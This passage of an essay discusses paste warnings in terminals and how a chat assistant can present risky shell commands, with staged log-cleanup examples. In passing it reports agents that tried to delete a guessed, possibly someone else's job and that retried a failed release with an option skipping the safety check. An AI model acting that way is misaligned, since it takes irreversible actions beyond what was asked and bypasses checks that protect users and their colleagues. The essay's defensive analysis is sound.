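- nobody has opened Terminal in the past 30 days
- the user has never clicked "Paste Anyway"

Under these conditions, even pasting "hello world" triggers the alert. acodega concludes that Apple doesn't examine the pasted text, but this is probably true only of the first form. Wardle (2026) reverse-engineered the feature in *No Paste for You!* and found that a macOS security component receives the full text and the names of the source and destination apps. Apple needs something like this to recognise known malware. Apple may have changed the rules since these analyses.

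Most developers will never see the first form, because it is turned off on a Mac if the user has the code editor VS Code or the development tool Docker, or has recently used Terminal. The second form wouldn't catch a `find` command with a misplaced `-delete` either, because that command isn't malware.

The first form appears so rarely that people have little chance to get used to it. But one click on "Paste Anyway" turns it off permanently, so someone who pastes a harmless command today will get no alert if they paste a scammer's command next month. The alert also doesn't display the command, as a reader complained under MacRumors' *macOS 26.4 Introduces New Security Feature for Terminal Commands*. It warns about scammers in general, so the user has to judge the command without seeing it.

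There seem to be no published figures on how many people see the alert or how many then paste anyway. AppleInsider's *Mac Script Editor becomes new entry point for ClickFix malware* reports that attackers have since moved to a different Mac app, which suggests the alert got in their way but doesn't show how many people it protected.

### Paste warnings in other terminals

Other terminals have had paste warnings for longer, though most respond to the form of the text and not to what the command does.

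| Terminal or tool | When it interrupts | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's Terminal | An occasional user pastes from a browser or chat, or the text contains known malware | Nearly everything a developer pastes |
| BlockBlock, a free add-on for Macs | Someone pastes into a terminal with the keyboard shortcut | Pasting with the mouse, and later pastes after one approval |
| Windows Terminal | The text has more than one line | Single-line commands |
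| iTerm2, a terminal for Macs | The text has more than one line | Single-line commands |
| Bash | After every paste, it waits for the Return key | Any command, once the person presses Return |

Patrick Wardle, who wrote BlockBlock, explains in *ClickFix* (2026) that the tool responds to a paste by pausing the terminal, showing the copied text and asking whether to continue. It then allows further pastes in the same session so that people don't tire of the alert. Wardle designed it mainly for people who rarely use a terminal and would find an alert unusual. Someone who pastes commands all day would approve the first one and have no protection for the rest of the session.

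Windows Terminal's warning also displays the text. In *WinTerm Multi-Line Paste Flag Is Helpful*, Tittel describes pressing the paste shortcut by accident and being glad of the chance to cancel. Users can control the program's warnings in its settings. According to the forum thread *Show Warning On Multiline Paste In Terminal*, iTerm2 narrowed its warning in version 3.0.14 to appear only when the shell was waiting for a command and an extra component was installed. A menu setting restores the broader warning.

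Warnings about multiple lines exist because a line break in pasted text can act like the Return key and run a command before the person has read it. *Disabling bracketed paste mode*, a page from the manual for the terminal program PuTTY, explains that modern versions of Bash prevent this by highlighting pasted text and not running it until the person presses Return. This leaves time to read the command without adding another pop-up, but the person can still press Return without reading it.

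### From approving a command to pasting one

No published experiment seems to have planted a dangerous command in a chat answer and counted how many developers ran it. The closest evidence is Lit and colleagues' study of bad advice about laptop settings. The 13.6% figure doesn't necessarily apply to pasting, because several of its likely causes are weaker there, though others are just as strong.

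Fatigue from repeated prompts should matter less when developers paste commands. Someone who asks a chat assistant for a command usually gets one answer to a question they have just thought about, rather than fifty requests in a row. That makes the answer more like a plan, and Claude Code's users often reject plans. Developers who paste a command also usually run it on a system they care about, unlike Anthropic's testers. Both differences suggest that people would stop more dangerous commands when pasting.

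A person who copies a command has already decided that they want it, whereas an agent's prompt is about a command the agent chose. If the developer refuses that command, the agent can look for another way. A developer who decides not to paste a command still has the original problem, such as a full disk, and has to find another solution alone. But people sometimes change their minds after copying. In Fischer's experiment on Stack Overflow, people who saw a reminder after copying insecure code often dropped it.

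A developer who doesn't know the tool can miss the same mistake in a permission prompt and in a chat answer. In Hossain's study, people shown the basic prompt averaged 57% on a test of whether they understood the request, compared with 82% for those shown the fullest one. Anthropic's experiment can't distinguish testers who didn't read the prompt from those who read it and saw nothing wrong.

Some developers also prefer to carry out the riskiest actions themselves. One of Salerno's interviewees asks an agent why it wants to delete something and, if the reason is good, would rather do the deletion by hand. Another would probably change system settings personally instead of letting an agent do it. This is a safeguard if they work out the command on their own, but if they copy the agent's command, they run the most dangerous commands without a classifier checking them.

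## How an assistant should present a risky command

A chat assistant can't stop a command once someone has copied it, so it can only influence what happens through the answer it writes. Before writing, it has to judge how risky the command is, find out what it doesn't know, look for a safer command and decide whether to warn. These steps work best in that order, because a safer command can make a warning unnecessary.

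No published experiment seems to have tested this kind of answer on people who paste commands from a chat. The advice below relies on experiments with code, warnings and permission prompts, and in places on reasoning alone.

### Judging the risk

How an assistant should present a risky command depends mostly on whether the person can undo it, how much it affects, what privileges it runs with, and how much the assistant knows about the person's system.

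| Command | Can the person undo it? | Reach | Privileges | What the assistant doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `df -h` | Nothing to undo | None | Ordinary | Nothing important |
| `git reset --hard` | Not for edits outside version control | One project | Ordinary | Whether there are such edits |
| `find /var/log/shop … -delete` | Only from a backup | One folder and everything inside it | Often administrator | Who still needs the logs |
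| `chmod -R 777` on a folder | With difficulty, because it overwrites the old permissions | Every account on the computer | Often administrator | What else is in the folder |

Higher privileges make other mistakes worse, because a typo that does nothing from an ordinary account can delete a system folder with `sudo`.

Some irreversible commands carry little risk, such as deleting files that a program can regenerate in a minute, provided the assistant has confirmed that the folder contains those files. The worst combination is a permanent change to a target that the assistant has guessed. Anthropic describes an agent that was asked to "cancel my job", searched for the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although the job could have belonged to someone else. A chat assistant guesses in the same way when it fills in a folder or server name that the person never mentioned.

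Commands that delete nothing can also be dangerous. Claude Code's auto mode has more than twenty default rules for blocking actions, including rules against switching off logging, installing a new login key, running code from an unfamiliar source and skipping safety checks on shared systems. In one of Anthropic's examples, a command to release software failed a preliminary check, and the agent retried with an option that skips the check. A chat assistant could easily suggest the same option to someone who asks how to get past the error.

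*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, January 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, uses similar criteria. It tells the model to weigh how likely harm is, how severe and reversible it would be, and how many people it would affect.

### Asking for missing facts

A question is worth asking if the answer would change the command and the person is likely to know it. "Do you have to keep these logs for a set time?" meets both conditions, but "Is it safe to delete them?" doesn't, because the person may be relying on the assistant to know.

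Whether a command is dangerous sometimes depends on one fact. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game, played about 40,000 times, in which people judged agents' requests. One disputed request involved `.zshrc`, a file of shell settings. Many developers keep access keys in this file, so an agent that reads it also sees the keys. The risk is lower for developers who keep their keys in a separate file. Neither an agent nor a chat assistant can tell where a developer keeps them.

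An assistant can often find out what it needs to know by suggesting a command that only reads information, then having the developer paste the output into the chat. For example, `hostname` prints the name of the computer, which may reveal that the terminal belongs to the live server, and `git status` lists files with uncommitted changes. The assistant shouldn't ask for the contents of a file like `.zshrc`, because the developer might paste their keys along with everything else.

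In an experiment, Kharma and colleagues taught developers to state four things in their prompts: what the code should do, which software versions it would run on, what limits applied (such as who may access what), and what security they were assuming. The developers wrote safer code after the training, which gives some support for having an assistant collect such facts before it presents a risky command. But the developers provided the facts without being asked, the training also included other material, and the tasks involved writing code rather than running commands.

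Someone with a full disk won't want to answer five questions before getting any help. Askell and Carlsmith list unnecessary clarifying questions among the faults they want the model to avoid. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's equivalent document, also discourages trivial questions. If a request remains unclear, the model should give a safe guess where possible, state its assumptions and ask whatever it still needs to know, according to the *Model Spec*. For the full disk, the assistant can ask about the log rules and include a harmless first step in the same reply.

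### Choosing the safest command that does the job

The developer in the first section needs disk space, and deleting the logs is only one way to get it. Compressing them with `gzip` usually frees most of the space, because log files are repetitive text, and the developer can still read them afterwards. OpenAI gives a similar example in which a user asks the assistant to delete old promotional emails. It recommends that the assistant offer to archive them instead, so that the user can recover any they later need.

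The safer command has to solve the developer's problem. Moving the logs to another folder on the same disk frees no space, and a developer who discovers this will probably delete them next. Compressing them can fail too, because `gzip` writes the compressed copy before it removes the original, and a completely full disk has no room for both.

The safer command is often a narrower one. If a program can't write to a folder, the assistant can suggest giving that program's account access to the folder, instead of using `chmod -R 777` to give everyone access. The assistant can also leave out options that turn off a tool's safeguards. On Linux, `rm -rf` deletes a folder without asking, while `rm -rI` asks once before it starts. Someone who pastes the command without reading it will still see the question, though they can answer yes without thinking.

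Replacing the risky command has indirect support from the PyCrypto experiment, where the warnings offered a secure alternative.

### Deciding whether to warn

Even the safest suitable command carries some risk. A warning is worthwhile if the loss it prevents, on average, is greater than the loss caused by the interruption. This is true when p × r × L > c, where p is the chance that running the command causes harm, r is the share of harmful runs that the warning prevents, L is the size of the loss, and c is the loss from interrupting the person.

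Without a warning, the expected loss is p × L. With one, it falls to p × (1 − r) × L, but the person also pays c. The assistant should therefore warn if:

**p × r × L > c**

The numbers below are invented, and losses are in minutes of work. In this example, a warning prevents a quarter of harmful runs (r = 25%) and takes 15 seconds (0.25 minutes).

| Command | p | L | p × r × L | Warn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
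| Delete old logs | 2% | 600 minutes | 3 minutes | Yes |
| Compress old logs | 0.5% | 40 minutes | 0.05 minutes | No |
| Restart a test server | 1% | 10 minutes | 0.025 minutes | No |

L should include losses to colleagues and customers, who had no say in the decision. The downside c should include the chance that a warning scares someone away from a safe command they needed.

An assistant won't know these values for a particular server. The rule is more useful to designers of assistants, because they could estimate r by comparing what users do with and without a warning. The rule is least reliable when the loss would be enormous and nobody can estimate its probability, such as the loss of a company's only copy of its customer database. Warning then makes sense even if the loss seems very unlikely.

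### How frequent warnings make each one weaker

The calculation so far treats r as fixed, but habituation lowers it as people see more warnings.

Suppose a developer runs 100 suggested commands in a month, five like the log deletion and 95 like the server restart. Suppose also that r falls from 25% to 5% if every command carries a warning. These numbers are invented too.

| | Warn about the 5 deletions | Warn about all 100 commands |
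|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful runs each warning prevents (r) | 25% | 5% |
| Loss prevented | 15 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Time spent on warnings | 1.25 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Net result | 13.75 minutes saved | 21.5 minutes lost |

Warning about everything would prevent less harm than warning selectively, even if warnings took no time to read. In this example, the 95 extra warnings take 12 minutes off the time saved by preventing bad deletions, or about eight seconds per warning. Adding the 15 seconds spent reading it, each unnecessary warning wastes about 23 seconds.

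But the warning about deleting logs would still be worthwhile at r = 5%, because it would prevent 0.6 minutes of loss and take up 0.25 minutes. It would remain worthwhile until r fell below about 2%. Habituation is therefore a reason to drop minor warnings and keep the serious ones.

OpenAI also warns that too many confirmations for trivial actions "could habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". Askell and Carlsmith list excessive warnings and disclaimers among an assistant's faults.

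### Do experts need warnings?

Experienced developers find warnings tiresome, and under the rule they are partly right. If an expert's chance of a harmful log deletion is 0.1% instead of 2%, the warning prevents only 0.15 minutes of loss on average, less than the 0.25 minutes it takes. Apple similarly doesn't show its Terminal alert to people who use Terminal regularly.

An assistant rarely knows how expert someone is. Knowing a tool well also doesn't prevent every mistake. A developer who has used `find` for 20 years may not know that the auditor wants 90 days of logs. The security specialists in Oh's study also accepted insecure suggestions while concentrating on getting a program to work.

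One short factual sentence is a reasonable compromise. "This permanently deletes every log older than 30 days" takes about two seconds (0.03 minutes) to read. Even if it prevented only 10% of the expert's harmful runs, it would save 0.06 minutes on average. It also avoids telling experts to be careful, which is the part they find tiresome.

### Does a warning just shift the blame?

A warning can also protect whoever gave it. If an assistant ends every answer with "review this command before running it", the developer is no better able to review it, but the chat history now shows that they were told to. After the incident at Meta, the company's spokesperson pointed to the answer's disclaimer.

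Askell and Carlsmith worry about the same habit when models recommend professional help. They argue that a model trained to always recommend it, even when this doesn't serve the person, could learn to care more about "covering myself" than about the person's needs.

A useful warning gives the developer something to check. "If these are the only copies of last year's orders, stop here" does this, but "use at your own risk" doesn't. Even a clear warning doesn't make up for a poor choice of command, such as deletion when compression would have worked.

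### Techniques for laying out the answer

None of the techniques below counts as tested, because that would require a study of people pasting commands from a chat. "Inferred" means a related experiment supports the technique. "Untested" means the experiments on code, warnings and permission prompts didn't cover it, though research in other fields may have.

| Technique | What it helps with | Status |
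|---|---|---|
| Asking for missing facts | A command that doesn't suit the system | Inferred from Kharma's training study |
| Offering a safer command | Harm from the original command | Inferred from the PyCrypto experiment |
| Warning selectively | Running a harmful command without noticing | Inferred from studies of warnings and habituation |
| Listing before deleting | A wrong folder or a missing condition | Inferred from Hossain's study of prompts |
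| Trial run | Unexpected changes | Inferred from the same study |
| Stating the consequence first | A valid command with an unwanted effect | Inferred, but the evidence for the order is weak |
| Backup | Recovery after a mistake | Untested |
| Placeholder that fails if left unedited | Pasting without adapting the command | Untested |
| Destructive step in its own block | Copying everything at once | Untested |
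| Source and date | Outdated information | Untested |

Some of these techniques have a certain technical effect. For example, a dry run that works properly changes nothing on the computer. But it's uncertain whether people will run it, read the output and notice a problem.

**Listing before deleting** means running the same search without the deletion. With `find`, the assistant can replace `-delete` with `-print` and leave the conditions unchanged, because otherwise the list may not match what the second command will delete. For `rm`, the developer can put `echo` in front, so that `echo rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*` prints the command the shell would have run. If the variable is empty, the output begins with `rm -rf /bin` or another system folder, which most developers would recognise as a disaster.

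Hossain's volunteers stopped more unsafe requests when they saw an action's exact details. A list of files gives the person similar details, but one with 4,000 entries is too long to read, so the assistant should also suggest counting the files or adding up their sizes.

Many tools have a built-in trial run. Google's *CLI guidelines* say that `--dry-run` should show what a command would do without making any changes. Janetakis, who teaches courses for developers, uses it before copying files to a backup drive with `rsync --delete`, which removes anything from the backup that is no longer on the main disk. Replacing the `f` in `git clean -xfd` with an `n` lists the files that would be deleted without deleting them. The assistant has to know that the tool supports a trial run, since a made-up option would at best produce an error.

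Backups limit the damage when every check has failed. For instance, the assistant can suggest copying a settings file before the developer edits it. If a disk is full, a backup of large logs has to go on a different disk, because a copy on the same one would make the problem worse. The developer should also check that the backup opens, ideally by restoring one file from it.

**Placeholders** mark what the person has to fill in. A good one makes the command fail if nobody edits it. For example, `find LOG_FOLDER -delete` deletes nothing unless a folder with that name exists. A realistic placeholder such as `/dev/sda` is more dangerous, because that is often the main disk on a Linux computer. Angle brackets are also risky, since the shell uses them to read from and write to files. If someone runs `cp <old-file> settings.conf` unedited and a file called `old-file` exists, the shell empties `settings.conf`.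 A variable that nobody has set can be even worse, as the `BUILD_DIR` example showed. Writing it as `${BUILD_DIR:?}` makes the shell stop with an error if the variable is unset or empty.

**Separate blocks** work because many chat windows put a copy button on each block of code. If the command that lists the files shares a block with the command that deletes them, one click copies both, and the files are gone before anyone has read the list. With separate blocks, the developer has to come back to copy the deletion command.

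People may still paste a staged answer whole, even when its commands are in separate blocks. The assistant can put a placeholder in the destructive step so that it fails if someone pastes everything. For irreplaceable data, it can leave the destructive command out until the person has posted the list. This protects better but requires another exchange, and an impatient developer may find the command elsewhere without any of the checks.

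An assistant should state the consequence of a risky command before giving the command, because someone who copies a block as soon as they see it may never read the text below it. Hossain's study supports including the consequence but does not show where it should go. The assistant should also explain what the command does, not how popular it is.

**A source and date** help developers notice when advice is out of date. The engineer at Amazon might have been more careful if the answer had included the wiki page's name and the date of its last update. An assistant answering from memory often can't name a real source, and inventing one would be worse than admitting it has none. It can instead state which version of a tool the command is for and explain how to check the installed version.

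### Checking the result and undoing it

The assistant should describe what the developer will see if the command works, because Li's tests showed that the absence of an error is poor evidence of success. For example, "The available space should go up" tells the developer what to check in the output of `df -h`. If the space doesn't change after a deletion, a program may still have one of the deleted files open, and Linux frees the space only when the program closes it.

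The assistant should put instructions for undoing a change before the command if they depend on preparation, since a developer can't restore a backup they never made. If a command can't be undone, the assistant should say so plainly.

### One answer rewritten

The developer's original answer was a single line:

`find /var/log/shop -name "*.log" -mtime +30 -delete`

A staged reply could read as follows.

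> This answer compresses your old logs instead of deleting them, because companies often have to keep logs for a set time. Do you know how long you have to keep yours? You only need the number for step 3.
>
> Step 1: See which logs are older than 30 days. These commands change nothing.
>
> ```
> hostname
> df -h /var/log/shop
> find /var/log/shop -type f -name "*.log" -mtime +30 -exec ls -lh {} +
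> ```
>
> Stop here if the first line doesn't name the server you mean, the list contains anything but the shop's logs, or anything else looks wrong.
>
> Step 2: Compress them. This replaces each file on the list with a smaller one whose name ends in `.gz`. You can read it with `zless` or restore the original with `gunzip`.
>
> ```
> find /var/log/shop -type f -name "*.log" -mtime +30 -exec gzip {} +
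> df -h /var/log/shop
> ```
>
> The available space should go up. If you see "No space left on device", the disk had no room for a compressed copy, and the original is still there. If you see "Permission denied", check the folder name again before you try with `sudo`.
>
> Step 3: Delete the oldest logs, but only if you still need space. Deletion is permanent, so first check that you have a backup or that nobody needs these files. In both commands, replace KEEP_DAYS with the number of days you have to keep logs. This one only lists the files:
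>
> ```
> find /var/log/shop -type f -name "*.log.gz" -mtime +KEEP_DAYS -print
> ```
>
> This one deletes every file on that list:
>
> ```
> find /var/log/shop -type f -name "*.log.gz" -mtime +KEEP_DAYS -delete
> ```
>
> Run `df -h /var/log/shop` again to see the space you gained. These commands are for the standard Linux version of `find` and are based on general knowledge of Linux, so any rules your company has about logs take priority.

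Someone who pastes all the blocks at once will compress the logs before reading the list, but `gunzip` can reverse that. Both commands in step 3 will fail because `KEEP_DAYS` isn't a number, and `find` will stop before it looks at any files. The placeholder also makes the developer think about the retention rule, the one fact that neither `find` nor the assistant could supply.

The reply still has weaknesses. A program that looks for old logs by name won't find the compressed ones. A developer who doesn't know the retention rule can type `30` and continue. The reply is also more than 250 words long, and reading that much for every answer would be exhausting. If the developer has already said which server it is, how long the company keeps logs and where the backups are, the assistant can fill in those facts and give only the list, the consequence and the deletion.

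### What AI companies tell their models to do

The section on side effects in OpenAI's October 2025 *Model Spec* tells the model to prefer actions that are easy to reverse, and to prepare for irreversible ones by making backups, doing a trial run, recording what it has done and explaining how to reverse it. Users can't override this section. It covers actions the model takes itself, such as deleting files or sending emails, but an assistant could follow the same steps by writing them into its answer, as in the staged reply. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully behave as the document describes.

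Anthropic's guidance can be read as supporting either more or less caution about commands that a developer will paste and run. Askell and Carlsmith generally consider direct harm worse than harm that occurs through another person's free choice. They compare a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar. By this reasoning, a model should be more careful about running a command that deletes logs than about suggesting one. This is a sensible way to assign blame, but the logs are lost either way, and a developer who doesn't understand the command hasn't made much of a choice.

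They also hold a model to a higher standard for what it does unasked. If a developer asks how to free up disk space and the model suggests deleting files, that method is largely the model's choice. They want the model to volunteer information the person would probably want, though they call this only a weak duty. A developer would nearly always want to know that a command is irreversible.

### What command-line products do

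Coding agents have firmer controls. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, combines a sandbox with an approval policy, which OpenAI says sets when Codex must ask the user. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always asks for approval before it uses a connected tool in a way that the tool marks as destructive. Its local sandbox has no network access by default. OpenAI says users can add rules that allow or forbid particular commands outside the sandbox, or make Codex ask first.

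OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes an automatic reviewer that can handle many of these approvals for the user. It is designed to block destructive actions with a significant risk of irreversible damage, much like the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode.

None of these controls applies to a command that someone pastes into an ordinary terminal, but the program it starts can have its own safeguards, which work however the command was entered. In *Command Line Interface Guidelines*, Prasad, Firshman and colleagues encourage developers to think of using such a program as a conversation, in which the user can do a trial run of a complex operation and confirm that everything looks right "before they do something scary". They also warn against silently correcting a mistyped command and running the result, because a wrong guess can be dangerous when the command changes something.

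A chat assistant's window could give destructive commands a different copy button, or keep the button inactive until the person has filled in the placeholders. Fischer's nudges on Stack Overflow, which included a reminder when people copied insecure code, give some reason to expect this to help, but the idea is untested.

### When not to paste at all

Some actions are unsuitable for pasting, however carefully the assistant presents them. Depending on the action, it is better to put it in a script that a colleague reviews, run it from an account with fewer rights, or have an agent run it in a sandbox.

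A reviewed script is better for anything that people will repeat, run on several servers or struggle to undo. The shop's logs will fill the disk again in a few months, so the lasting solution is `logrotate`, a standard Linux tool that compresses and deletes logs on a schedule. Its settings fit in a short file, which the team can keep in version control and review once. A colleague who reads "keep 30 days" there can mention the auditor. However, a mistake in the file will repeat until somebody notices.

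A restricted account limits the damage when both the person and the assistant are wrong. If an account can change only the shop's logs, a misplaced `-delete` can't affect the database. For a question about data, the assistant can suggest connecting with a read-only account. This protection disappears when the developer puts `sudo` in front of the command, so "Permission denied" is a reason to check the command before asking for more rights.

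A sandboxed agent suits work that takes many attempts, such as finding out why a program won't install. Each failed attempt stays inside the sandbox, and the agent can read the error messages itself instead of waiting for someone to paste them. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that companies need records that explain what an agent did, and pasted commands rarely leave them. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, responded to Anthropic's August 2026 results by arguing for agents that have no access to data or tools that could cause harm. He pointed out that classifiers still miss some attacks and might not recognise a malicious package that poses as a routine step in running a project's tests.

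A sandbox doesn't suit work on the live server's disk, because the agent would need access to the files that the sandbox protects. But an agent could write the `logrotate` settings in a sandbox and test them on copies of a few logs. A colleague could then review the settings before anyone installs them on the server.
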